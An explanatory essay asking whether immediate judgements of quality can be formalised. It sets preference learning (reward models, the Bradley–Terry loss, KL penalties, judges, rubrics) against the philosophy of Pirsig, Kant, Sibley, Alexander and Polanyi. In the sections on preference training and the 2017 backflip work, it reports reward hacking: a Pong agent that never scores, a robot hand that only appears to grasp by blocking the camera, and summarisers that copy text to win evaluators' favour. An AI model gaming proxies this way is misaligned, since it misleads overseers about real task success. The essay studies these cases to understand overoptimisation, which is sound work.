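# Can Immediate Judgements of Quality Be Formalised? Tacit Standards and Learning from Human Preference

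## What does it mean to formalise a judgement of quality?

An immediate judgement of quality is a verdict of better or worse that a person reaches without consciously applying criteria. Readers judge stories this way, as mathematicians do proofs and engineers do designs. To formalise such a judgement is to replace it with something explicit, such as a written standard, a formula or a computer program. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether anyone can formalise tacit knowledge, which people show in what they do but have not stated, or cannot state. The question now also matters in practice to AI developers, who train language models on large records of people choosing one output over another.

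Suppose an evaluator (a person whose comparisons or scores developers use to train or test a model) reads two short stories written to the same instruction, which was to hide something from the reader until the very end. By the last line she knows that the second is better, and she selects it. When a colleague asks why, she says that it works and the other one doesn't, but she can't explain any further.

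Real studies come fairly close to this. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology each compared 60 pairs of machine-written stories, some of them written to that premise. For each pair they chose a winner overall and on five separate qualities, and could add a comment. They left 112 comments across 420 readings, so most readings recorded only their choices, without reasons. A blank comment box doesn't prove that the reader had no reason, and the median time per pair was 5.2 minutes, so these were not strictly snap judgements.

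Someone who sets out to formalise the evaluator's judgement might be after any of three things.

Stating the standard means writing criteria that another judge could use to reach the same verdicts. Perhaps a critic who had watched the evaluator choose stories for a month could write half a page about withheld information and fair clues, and a stranger using that page would choose the same stories.

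Predicting a person's judgements means building a computable function whose outputs match her verdicts on new cases. People don't have to be able to read the function, so it can consist of a few billion numerical parameters.

A target for optimisation is a function that still tracks quality after developers have trained a system to score highly on it. That training changes the stories the function scores.

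### How the three come apart

The evaluator's silence tells us that she has not stated her standard. It tells us little about whether a machine could predict her. *StoryAlign* (2026) describes a model for scoring stories, built from about 100,000 pairs in which one story counts as better than the other, and the training did not require a written account of what makes a story good. (The labels are less direct than that figure suggests. About 6,000 pairs come entirely from human-written stories, with readers' engagement on publishing platforms as the signal. For others the researchers assumed that a model writes better when it works from a human author's continuation, and they checked the assumption on 20 pairs.)

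A list of criteria may fall short of a stated standard. The seven students had definitions of authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotion provocation and narrative complexity at the top of every page. On average, two students picked the same overall winner 51.9% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. One explanation is that the definitions included no instructions for weighing the five qualities against each other, and the students' choices suggest that they weighed them differently. This can't be the full explanation, because agreement on the single qualities was nearly as low, from 52.1% for narrative complexity to 59.2% for empathy. The same scale had worked better on an older collection of stories, which included the output of many weaker models. It seems to separate good stories from poor ones but to fail when both stories are competent.

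Even criteria that people can apply consistently do not amount to a computable function, because someone still has to read the story to judge whether, for example, "the dialogue is good". Researchers now often give the criteria to a language model and have it score the text, and the story comparison did this too. On the older collection, the scoring model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.644 with the average human ratings, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. That figure is probably too high, since the final set-up was chosen using the same stories. In each of the 60 new pairs, one story came from a model with extra training in step-by-step reasoning and the other from a model without it. The scoring model rated the reasoning model's story higher in 59 of the 60 pairs, while the students gave the reasoning model 55.2% of their votes. In one pair, all seven students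 preferred the other story. One comment praised its imagery and dialogue, and another complained that the reasoning model's story took too long to reach the premise. The scoring model still rated the reasoning model's story higher, both overall and on engagement, where no student had favoured it.

So a function can predict verdicts on one set of stories and fail on the next, even before anyone trains a model to score well on it. Such training makes the problem worse. Suppose developers have a function that predicts our evaluator's choices well on the kinds of stories she has already read, and they train a story-writing model to raise its score. The training rewards whatever scores highest, including stories the function overrates, so the model learns to produce many of them. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

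### Preference training, step by step

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI give the clearest account of the standard procedure in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Their task was to summarise Reddit posts.

They began with a language model that had already learned to write summaries from human examples. For each post, they sampled summaries from several sources, including this model, and showed evaluators two at a time. The evaluator picked the better one, and the record of that choice is called a preference label. The team collected 64,832 of these comparisons.

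Next they fitted a reward model (sometimes called a preference model), a model trained on preference labels to score outputs. Theirs was a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the parameters so that the summaries evaluators chose tend to score higher than those they rejected.

Then they trained the summariser itself by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method. The summariser writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the summariser's parameters to make high-scoring summaries more likely. Developers can repeat the whole cycle with new comparisons. Evaluators preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with the reward model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned from examples.

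The quantity that the summariser learns to maximise is the score minus a penalty for moving far from its starting point:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the post, $y$ the summary, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the probability that the model being trained assigns to the summary, and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ the probability that the starting model assigned to it. $\beta$ sets how heavily the model is penalised for drifting from the starting model. Suppose a summary scores 1.2 and has become ten times as likely as it was at the start. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so if $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.23 and the summary's final reward is 0.97. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained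 on, where the reward model's scores deserve some trust.

An earlier OpenAI project relied even more on the penalty. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a model to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. They asked evaluators about style and used the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so the learned score covered only part of what makes a continuation good.

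However, the penalty can't correct errors in the labels. In the same project, the models trained to summarise became what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers", lifting whole sentences from the source. Evaluators liked the results. The researchers suspected that some evaluators checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. A reward model that predicts such verdicts perfectly has learned the shortcut along with the judgement.

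*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the work behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, extended the procedure from summaries to general instructions. Evaluators ranked between four and nine responses at once, so each ranking produced between six and 36 pairwise comparisons to use as labels.

### From choices to scores: the Bradley–Terry model

Fitting a reward model requires a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, and Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on learning from human feedback, derives the modern form. Give each item a hidden strength $p$, always positive. The chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the combined strength:

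$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

Strengths that must stay positive are awkward to learn, so write each one as $p = e^{r}$, where the score $r$ can be any number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_A}$ gives

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \text{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B)$$

The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises further above the other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

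The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the evaluator really made:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \, \text{sigmoid}(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the reward model scores the first of the two stories 0.4 and the second 1.2. The gap is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model gives a 69% chance that the evaluator picks the second story. She does pick it, so the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. Had she picked the first, the loss would have been −log 0.31, or about 1.17. Had the model scored both stories the same, the loss would have been −log 0.5 whichever she picked, which is also about 0.69, but only by coincidence. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over all the pairs, and confident mistakes add the most to that loss.

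The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would have given the same results as 1.2 and 0.4, so a score of 1.2 does not by itself mean that the story is good. The labels have the same limit, because they record only which story the evaluator picked, whether both were bad or both were good.

The model also assumes that one score per item is enough. If A beats B with probability 0.69 and B beats C with probability 0.69, the score gaps add up to 1.6 and A must beat C with probability 0.83. But real readers can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no assignment of scores can reproduce that. The formula also gives the same 0.69 for one evaluator who wavers and for a hundred evaluators of whom 69 firmly prefer the second story and 31 firmly prefer the first. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well, which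 seems fair.

### Why comparisons? The backflip of 2017

Learning from comparisons already existed, but Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that it could train deep neural networks with a manageable amount of human time. Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and for many tasks, such as scrambling an egg, it is unclear how to write one. The team therefore wanted a way to teach tasks for which people can "recognize" the right behaviour but cannot demonstrate it.

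Their best-known example is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. A person watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and chose the clip that came closer to a backflip. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of the person's time, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat. In the team's other experiments, hired evaluators took three to five seconds per comparison on average, which is much closer to an immediate judgement than the five minutes the students spent on a pair of stories.

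A backflip is hard to specify, but it can be done. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, includes a reward function that team members wrote by hand in two hours. It multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor combining height and two further terms for the robot's motion. The robot trained on it did flip, though the post calls the result "a lot less elegant". The example shows that in this case recognising a good backflip was quicker than specifying one and led to a better-looking flip, but it doesn't show that some standards can never be stated. The claim that the flip looked better also rests on the team's own judgement, with no count of independent votes.

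The preference for comparisons over scores has similar support. Christiano and colleagues (2017) report that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, and Ziegler and colleagues later noted the same difficulty with scores. Both observations come from practice. Christiano and colleagues also ran a controlled test, but with simulated feedback taken from the task's true reward. Learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from scores on the robotics tasks, and neither was consistently better on Atari games.

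The same project also found that a learned reward that predicts human judgements can be a poor target for training. When the team collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, the learned reward captured part of the goal and the system maximised that part. In the game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on endlessly. Asking for new comparisons throughout training helped. In another case, the human evaluators were mistaken. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The team added visual cues to help evaluators judge depth.

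### How developers use preference data now

The practice has since spread, and developers still buy human comparisons on a large scale. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, as of 2026 even a smaller contract costs around 500,000 dollars and delivers labels in weekly batches over about six weeks. Evaluators often mark how strongly they prefer one response, but developers commonly keep only which response was preferred for training. Developers also try to collect comparisons on outputs from their current family of models, because labels on another model's outputs transfer less well.

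Many preference labels no longer come from people. Developers can have a language model choose the better response, or build pairs in which the better response is known in advance. Such a pair might be a correct and an incorrect answer to a mathematics problem, or two poems about goldfish, only one of which follows the instruction to start every sentence with the letter g. Lambert says the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown.

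Not every developer trains a separate reward model. Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment*, an essay from early 2024, explains direct preference optimisation, which derives its loss directly from the Bradley–Terry loss. It replaces the reward model's score with a measure of how much more likely a text is under the model being trained than under the starting model, so the preference pairs train the language model directly.

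Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, go further and say that developers now improve models primarily through written principles, written criteria and automatic checks. They offer this as background without measuring it, and the leading laboratories publish too little for outsiders to tell how much each method is used. If the claim is right, much of the effort has moved from predicting unexplained judgements towards stating standards in words and code.

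### Reward models, judges, rubrics and verifiers

The instruments that developers use to score outputs differ in what goes into them and in what a person can read off them.

A scalar reward model, the kind described so far, takes a text and returns one number without an explanation. Even the model's makers can find that number hard to interpret.

A generative reward model writes its reasoning before its verdict. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) presents one for storytelling and tests it on 500 pairs for which professional screenwriters gave both a choice and a written rationale. The model's verdict can be right even if the written reasoning did not produce it.

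A language-model judge is a general language model prompted to compare or grade outputs, like the artificial reader in the story comparison. Lambert reproduces a widely copied prompt with instructions to compare answers impartially on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore their length. He groups such judges with generative reward models, though in practice developers train a generative reward model for the job, whereas a judge needs only instructions.

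A rubric is a written list of criteria by which a person or a model scores an output. A verifier is a program that checks a property of an output, such as whether code passes its tests. Spangher and colleagues illustrate the limits of each. For a proposed change to software, a program can count the tests that used to fail and now pass. For an academic paper, a rubric can include the criterion that the work "compares to appropriate baselines", which a reader has to judge but which is easy enough to put into words. They give "elegant presentation" as an example of something that may matter to the verdict but that both a rubric and a verifier may miss.

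Any of these can serve as a training target, which makes each a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what is wanted. To measure the narrower matter of how well one predicts existing verdicts, researchers often use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a randomly drawn preferred item above a randomly drawn rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Suppose a magazine accepted three stories that a model scores at 2.0, 1.2 and 0.3, and rejected two that it scores at 0.4 and −0.5. Of the six possible pairs of an accepted and a rejected story, the accepted story scores higher in five, all but 0.3 against 0.4, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

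The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling them all would not change it. It also depends heavily on which items the good ones are compared with. If the magazine's rejected pile holds mostly incoherent drafts, a crude score that detects little more than grammar can have an AUC close to 1, but the AUC of the same score may drop to near 0.5 when every story in both piles is competent.

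## Why might quality be recognisable but not definable?

The evaluator who could say only that one story works and the other doesn't may lack practice at explaining her judgements. Some writers make the stronger claim that nobody could write down what she recognises, however long they tried, and the most widely read version of this argument is in a novel.

### Pirsig's classroom

In Robert Pirsig's *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* (1974), the narrator describes a writing teacher called Phaedrus, his name for the person he was before a mental breakdown. The story draws on Pirsig's own life. According to Philosophy Now, Pirsig was teaching English at Montana State College in 1959 when he noticed that his contract required him to teach "quality", and that the college had never made clear what it meant by the word.

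Phaedrus teaches writing by the standard method, in which students read a short essay, discuss how its author achieved certain effects and then write an imitation. The imitations seldom come close to the models, and often the students' writing gets worse. Every rule he finds has so many exceptions that he wishes he had never come across it. He decides that good authors wrote without rules, putting down whatever sounded right and changing it if it later sounded wrong, and that the rules came afterwards.

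Then a colleague says she hopes he is teaching Quality to his students. He thinks about this until three in the morning and finds that he has no idea what quality is. The next day he asks the class for 350 words on the question. Nobody seems to finish within the hour, and over the next two days students look at him with anger and fear when he passes them. He can't answer the question either. If nobody can say what quality is, then for practical purposes it doesn't exist, yet teachers base grades on it, and people pay fortunes for some things and throw others away.

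In the following chapters, Phaedrus shows the students that they can recognise what they failed to define. He reads two student essays aloud, one rambling and one excellent, and asks for a show of hands. Two students prefer the rambling essay and 28 prefer the excellent one. Later he has the class rank four papers at a time, and the average of their rankings is nearly always close to his own ranking.

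This is an anecdote, not an experiment. Nobody else can check the essays or the votes, and the teacher had a stake in the outcome. Even if everything happened as told, the show of hands was between two essays that differed greatly in quality. By contrast, the students in the previous section who read pairs of competent machine-written stories agreed on the better one barely more often than they would have by chance.

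A teacher's judgements can also closely match a class average even when the students hardly agree among themselves. Suppose each student in a class of 25 independently agrees with the teacher about a given pair of papers 60% of the time. Two students then agree with each other only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), which is about the rate in the story comparison. But the majority of the class agrees with the teacher about 85% of the time, because averaging cancels out individual differences.

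Where the students agreed, it may have been because they had all spent years in schools that rewarded similar kinds of writing, and had sat in this teacher's class. Their agreement might therefore reflect only this shared training, not a perception of something independent of it. This objection is a bigger problem for Pirsig than for anyone who wants to predict judgements. If schools pass on a standard mainly by marking examples, a model might also learn from marked examples what those schools reward.

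### Does recognising come before defining?

Phaedrus argues to his class that nobody can define quality, because people recognise it without thinking and definitions are products of formal thinking. Pirsig later adds that a person responds to the quality of a thing before identifying or analysing it, so anything the analysis produces leaves something out.

Even if people recognise quality before they can define it, quality could still be definable. People also recognise a friend's face without thinking, which was the philosopher Michael Polanyi's example of knowing more than we can tell, and computers can recognise faces too. How a person reaches a verdict doesn't limit how someone else can describe or compute what the person is responding to. It seems that a definition of good writing has to come from examples that people already find good, and it may miss what makes the next example good.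 This is a reason to expect any written standard to be incomplete, but it is little evidence about whether a function could predict people's verdicts.

*Zen and the Art of Prose Writing*, a post on the academic writing blog Inframethodology, offers a milder reading of the novel. It argues that Pirsig meant that we don't have to say what makes a text good, because its quality is obvious, rather than that we can't. On this reading, he gives no reason why someone couldn't write the standard down. The reading fits the novel's epigraph, in which Socrates asks whether we need anyone to tell us what is good. It is harder to reconcile with chapter 15, where Pirsig writes that "it all goes poof" when you try to say what quality is apart from the things that have it.

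In *Lila* (1991) Pirsig built a metaphysics on the idea. McWatt (2014) explains in *Robert Pirsig's Metaphysics of Quality* that Pirsig wanted to reunite art, religion and science in one framework. Pirsig calls quality the primary empirical reality of the world, not just a feature of essays, but still holds that it can't be defined. John Beasley, quoted in *A Review of John Beasley's "Understanding Quality"*, says Pirsig therefore admits that a metaphysics of quality is a contradiction in terms. The reviewer replies that all metaphysical systems have the same problem.

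A reader can believe that 28 out of 30 students noticed the same difference between two essays and still reject the idea that the world is made of Quality. That metaphysical idea also makes no particular prediction about essays, so no test of a formula or a reward model could count for or against it.

### Kant: a demand for agreement without a rule

Phaedrus was puzzled that people expect others to share their verdicts on quality but can't prove them. Immanuel Kant had already made this combination the defining feature of judgements of beauty in *Critique of the Aesthetic Power of Judgment* (1790). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* names his two basic conditions as subjectivity and universality. The judgement rests on a feeling of pleasure or displeasure, but the person making it claims that it holds for everyone.

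Kant illustrates the second condition by comparing the beautiful with the agreeable. A man who calls sparkling wine from the Canaries agreeable is happy to be corrected to "agreeable to me". It would be ridiculous for him to call a building or a poem "beautiful for me", because in calling it beautiful he demands that others agree, and if they don't, he says they lack taste. But he has no proof. Kant says there can be no rule that compels someone to acknowledge that a thing is beautiful. People want to look at the house or the flower for themselves, whatever principles they are given.

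Kant argues that we can expect others to share our pleasure in beauty because it comes from imagination and understanding working together freely, with no definite concept directing them. Everyone needs both faculties to know anything, so everyone should be able to feel the same harmony between them. The well-known difficulty is that we use these faculties to recognise any object, so his account may imply that everything we can recognise is beautiful.

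If Kant is right, nobody can state a standard of pure beauty that would prove something beautiful, but his view leaves plenty of room for prediction. "This rose is beautiful" is a judgement of taste, but a person who has compared many roses can conclude that roses in general are beautiful, which Kant calls a logical judgement based on aesthetic ones. He also describes a host who knows how to entertain his guests so that all of them are pleased. People say the host has taste, but according to Kant he relies on general rules learned from experience. A reward model that predicts which story people will choose is much like this host. Kant could accept that its predictions are accurate and still deny that it judges beauty.

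Kant would also deny that the function's predictions settle which story is better. He holds that a person who calls something beautiful is demanding that others agree, not predicting that they will, and that a whole room can judge wrongly, for instance because charm or self-interest influenced them. So a function could match every recorded choice and still misjudge quality if the people choosing did. David Hume, a generation earlier, had looked for the standard in the joint verdict of experienced critics.

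Kant's ban on rules applies only to what he calls free beauty, which we judge without any idea of what the thing is for. His examples include flowers, hummingbirds and the foliage on wallpaper. Horses and buildings have what he calls adherent beauty, because we judge them partly by what they are supposed to be. Much that would please the eye in another building would be wrong in a church. Kant allows rules for adherent beauty, though he calls them rules for uniting taste with reason and not rules of taste. A bridge design, a proof, or a story that has to hide something until the last line seems to belong in this second group, so his ban does not rule out a rubric for any of them.

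### Sibley: why a list of features is never enough

People often fail to define ordinary words. If Phaedrus had asked his class for 350 words on what makes a person lazy or intelligent, the students would probably have struggled too, but few people would conclude that laziness can't be analysed. Anyone who thinks quality is special has to show how it differs from laziness, as Frank Sibley tried to do in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959).

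Sibley distinguishes two kinds of remarks about art. Anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can say that a painting uses pale colours or that a novel has many characters. Saying that the painting is delicate or that the characters never come to life takes taste, by which he means an ability to notice things, not a set of likes and dislikes. He accepts that qualities of the second kind depend on features of the first, as when a vase is delicate because of its colour and curve. But he argues that no list of such features, however long, can guarantee that a thing is delicate.

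He gets there by comparing "delicate" with other words:

- Anything with four equal sides and four right angles is square.
- "Intelligent" has no fixed list of conditions. But being good at chess can only count towards intelligence, never against it, and with enough features of this kind nobody could deny that a person is intelligent.
- A contract, an example Sibley takes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, is valid once there is an offer and an acceptance, unless something such as fraud or duress defeats it.

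"Delicate" fits none of these patterns. Someone can tell us that a vase is pale pink, slightly curved and lightly mottled, with no angular or heavy features, and we can still wonder whether it is delicate, because it might be insipid instead. Sibley points out that the features typical of delicate things are almost the same as those typical of anaemic or washed-out ones. Regular metre can make one poem powerful and another monotonous, and a pale colour that is largely responsible for the delicacy of one picture can spoil another.

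He allows that conditions can rule an aesthetic word out. For example, a painting with only a few bars of very pale blue and grey on a fawn ground can't be garish. He also admits some exceptions, such as glassware, where thinner often does mean more delicate. But he denies that the problem is a shortage of words or extreme complexity. Even if we had a name or a sample for every shade and curve, he says, we still couldn't state the conditions for applying an aesthetic word.

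Sibley describes how critics persuade other people that a picture has some quality. They point to details such as flecks of colour or a dark mass in the corner, use metaphors, ask how flat the picture would look if a yellow were lighter, repeat themselves, and gesture. If this works, the other person sees the quality too. The critic has then supported a judgement about this picture without giving a test that could be used on others.

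An observant critic might write half a page about the evaluator's taste in stories. Sibley's argument rules out a page that would work for a stranger with no taste in stories, but it allows one that relies on the reader's own taste. If the page mentions "fair clues", a stranger who reads well can probably use it, because he can tell a fair clue from an unfair one. Sibley even notes that a description in aesthetic terms may sometimes be enough for another aesthetic term to apply, as when Johnson's dictionary defines "handsome" as "beautiful with dignity".

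Sibley's argument also doesn't fully account for the evaluator's choice, because he was writing about words like "graceful" and she said only that one story was better. *Aesthetic and Non-Aesthetic*, reprinted in 2001, distinguishes such verdicts from aesthetic judgements. In the 1959 paper, Sibley says he would also deny that "good" has criteria, but he doesn't argue for it there. A full account of her choice would have to explain both how she noticed that the ending was graceful and how she weighed that against a clumsy opening.

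### Replies to Sibley

Philosophers have raised several objections to Sibley's argument. In 1973 Ted Cohen objected to its division between words that require taste to apply and words that don't, because people with no special taste can apply "graceful" correctly in easy cases. Sibley had conceded something close to this, since he thought that almost everyone has some taste and that some uses of aesthetic words demand very little. Cohen's objection is encouraging for anyone trying to formalise judgement, because it suggests that rules might cover at least the easy cases.

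*Aesthetic Appraisal*, a reply in a philosophy journal, agrees with Sibley that no descriptive features are sufficient for an aesthetic term, but calls his talk of negative conditions misleading. The phrase is odd because if a picture painted entirely in pale pastels can't be garish, then some stronger colour is a necessary condition of being garish. So aesthetic terms do have necessary conditions, and a computer could check this one. A program built on such conditions could confidently reject some candidates, but it couldn't pick the best of the rest.

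Sibley also allowed for rules in his later work. *Normativity and Thick Aesthetic Concepts* (2016) discusses an essay in which he treats words like "elegant" as both describing a property and expressing an attitude towards it, and takes this to require rules for their use. Under such a rule, speakers should call something elegant only if it has the property and they mean to praise it. The rule doesn't help them find out whether something has the property, so it is compatible with his 1959 argument.

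The most fundamental objection is Kendall Walton's 1970 argument that how a work strikes us depends on the category we see it in. He imagined a society without painting that makes reliefs in the design of Picasso's *Guernica*, with the same colours and shapes but surfaces that protrude in different ways. Walton thought the flat original, which looks violent and dynamic to us, might look cold and lifeless to them. If he is right, a work's visible features don't determine its aesthetic character on their own. A function that predicts people's judgements of the work would also need information about what kind of work it is and what its audience has seen before.

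### A function without a rule

Sibley's position leaves room for a kind of formalisation that he didn't explore. He says that aesthetic qualities ultimately depend on ordinary features. Suppose this means that two texts can't differ in gracefulness unless they differ in some ordinary way, in their words or, if Walton is right, in their setting. Then for a fixed setting there is a function from texts to verdicts. If texts are 1,000 words long and drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, the number of possible texts is 1 followed by 4,000 zeros. A table that marked each one "graceful" or "not graceful" would be finite, so in principle a computer could look up the answer. But nobody could write the table out, and reading it wouldn't teach anyone what grace is.

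Even if quality has no definition, a function might still predict it. Sibley's main test is whether someone who accepts a description of a thing could still doubt that it is graceful. If they could, the description doesn't logically guarantee grace, but a prediction doesn't need that guarantee. A forecaster can't deduce tomorrow's rain from today's air pressure, but her forecasts may still be good.

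The harder problem is learning the function from a limited number of examples, which requires that similar texts mostly get similar verdicts. Sibley's observations are a bigger obstacle to this than his logic. He says that a slight change can make all the difference, and that a success and a failure in the manner of Degas may resemble each other more than either resembles a successful Fragonard. If that is typical, simple measures of similarity will be misleading. Whether richer measures would do better has to be tested empirically and can't be settled with examples chosen by a philosopher.

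Sibley imagines a man without taste who, perhaps to hide this, collects rules and generalisations by careful observation. By induction and clever guessing, he "might frequently say the right things". Sibley denies that this man has even begun to grasp what delicacy is. He adds that the man "might as easily have been wrong as right", which is hard to reconcile with his frequent success. Someone who is right often enough on new cases can predict quality in the sense that matters here, whether or not he perceives it himself.

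But Sibley also says that a small change could ruin the man's calculations without warning, and that people could easily fool him by calling something delicate and giving a false explanation. His rules could therefore be overoptimised if anyone used them as a target. A potter who earned a bonus for every vase that counted as delicate under the rules would soon make pale, thin, curved vases, and many of them would be insipid.

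### Alexander's list

The architect Christopher Alexander started from a claim that sounds like Pirsig's and then spent decades trying to define the quality. In *The Timeless Way of Building* (1979), he writes of a central quality in people, towns, buildings and wildernesses that "is objective and precise, but it cannot be named". He says the difference between a good building and a bad one is as objective as the difference between health and sickness. He tries words such as "alive", "whole" and "comfortable" and finds that each one misleads.

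Although he said the quality can't be named, he did not conclude that it has no structure. In his own summary, reproduced in *The Quality*, a page of extracts, he follows that statement immediately with a plan to define the quality in buildings and towns. The plan starts from the events that keep happening in a place, such as people sitting in a sunny window, and links them to geometric patterns in the space. The statement and the plan are compatible if "cannot be named" means only that no single word fits, because the quality could still have a long description.

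In *The Nature of Order*, published in the early 2000s, Alexander listed 15 structural properties that he repeatedly found in buildings and objects with life. They include levels of scale, strong centres, boundaries, alternating repetition, local symmetries, contrast, roughness, and simplicity and inner calm. The list comes much closer to stating a standard than Pirsig thought possible, though some of the properties are themselves hard to define. A program could count local symmetries or measure how the sizes of parts relate, but "good shape", another of the 15, and "inner calm" are aesthetic terms of the kind that Sibley said no list of plain features could guarantee.

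Like the students' five definitions, the list has no weights, so two architects could agree on all 15 properties and still rank two houses differently. If designers used the list as a target, it would have the same weakness as the rules of Sibley's man without taste, because they could add boundaries and repetition to a façade until it scored well but looked lifeless. Alexander still relied on people's judgement. To find out which of two things had more life, he put them side by side and asked people which was the better picture of their own self.

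## Does tacit knowledge rule out a formal model of judgement?

Sibley's argument was about words such as "delicate". Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, claimed much more broadly that everything people know, including a physicist's knowledge of an equation, depends on knowledge they can't state. If he is right, this is as true of taste in stories as of physics, and a written standard for taste would be incomplete for the same reason that a manual alone can't teach someone to ride a bicycle.

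### Polanyi: relying on the parts to see the whole

He set out this view in two books, *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), and more briefly in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), where he distinguishes two kinds of awareness. Someone who feels her way through a dark room with a stick attends to the wall at its tip. She relies on the feeling of the stick pressing against her palm, but doesn't attend to it. Polanyi calls her awareness of the wall focal and her awareness of the pressure subsidiary, and he thinks all skilled perception works like this. A doctor relies on a patient's symptoms while attending to the disease. The evaluator who preferred the second story presumably relied on its pacing, its clues and its last line while attending to how well the story worked, so she can't list what she relied on.

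According to Polanyi, people can't attend to a thing and rely on it at the same time. If you say the word "table" twenty times while concentrating on your lips and tongue, it stops meaning anything. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers can bring himself to a halt. Perhaps an evaluator who watches for separate features will likewise be unable to reach the verdict she would otherwise have given. But Polanyi also says that breaking a skill into its movements can help in training, and that picking apart a characteristic appearance deepens our understanding of it if we then put the pieces back together. His examples don't show how often analysis helps or harms, so we would need experiments to find out.

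His bicycle example shows what "can't tell" means here. To stay upright, a rider who starts to tip has to steer into a curve on the side she is falling towards. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, gives the rule for the curve's radius $r$, where $v$ is the speed and $a$ the angle of imbalance:

$$r \propto \frac{v^2}{a}$$

If a cyclist doubles her speed, the same tilt requires her to steer a curve with four times the radius to keep her balance. Polanyi argues that memorising this formula won't keep anyone on a bicycle. But a machine with a tilt sensor, a speedometer and a motor on the handlebars could use it. So physicists can state what the rider knows but can't put into words, and engineers can build from their statement. Polanyi accepts that people may find out how cyclists balance, and insists only that cyclists could do it before anyone found out.

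The same gap appears in an experiment that he took as striking confirmation of his theory. The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. People soon showed signs of expecting a shock when they saw those syllables, but couldn't say which ones they were. Yet the experimenters had chosen the syllables and could have written the list on a card. So when people can't say what they are responding to, that isn't evidence that it is complicated.

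Polanyi has a better argument about teaching. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can see the true shapes in a lung X-ray. Their teachers can point to examples, but each student has to take the last step alone and can't describe it afterwards. In a passage from *Personal Knowledge*, quoted in the Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, he says that an apprentice who watches a master picks up the rules of the art, including some that the master doesn't explicitly know. This is a reason to teach a skill through examples rather than written instructions, and developers also train reward models on examples.

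### Why a rule can't say how to apply itself

Polanyi concludes that a "wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable", because someone always has to understand and apply what is explicit. Two other philosophers had already argued for a similar conclusion by considering rules.

Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), argued against the idea that acting intelligently means first considering a rule and then following it. People can consider rules badly, by picking an irrelevant one or misjudging whether it fits the case. If considering a rule well required them to first consider another rule well, they could never start. So people must be able to do some things intelligently without first considering a rule.

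In Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil does well up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil replies that he is going on in the same way. The teacher can explain what "the same way" means, but the pupil can misunderstand that explanation too. Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't a further interpretation of it, and that people show this grasp in what they do. They apply the rule in the same way because they have had similar training and share a practice.

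Suppose the half page about our evaluator's taste includes the criterion "the clues must be fair". A new judge asks what counts as fair, and the critic adds that an attentive reader should have been able to guess the ending. The judge then asks how attentive, and whether guessing too early counts against the story. Each answer may help, but eventually he has to read a story and see for himself whether its clues are fair, which no text can do for him. A rubric therefore works best among people whose training is similar enough that they stop asking questions at the same point. For some criteria, almost everybody has enough training in common. Nearly any literate person can check that a story has fewer than 1,000 words, so the regress gives no reason to expect disagreement about whether a story meets that limit.

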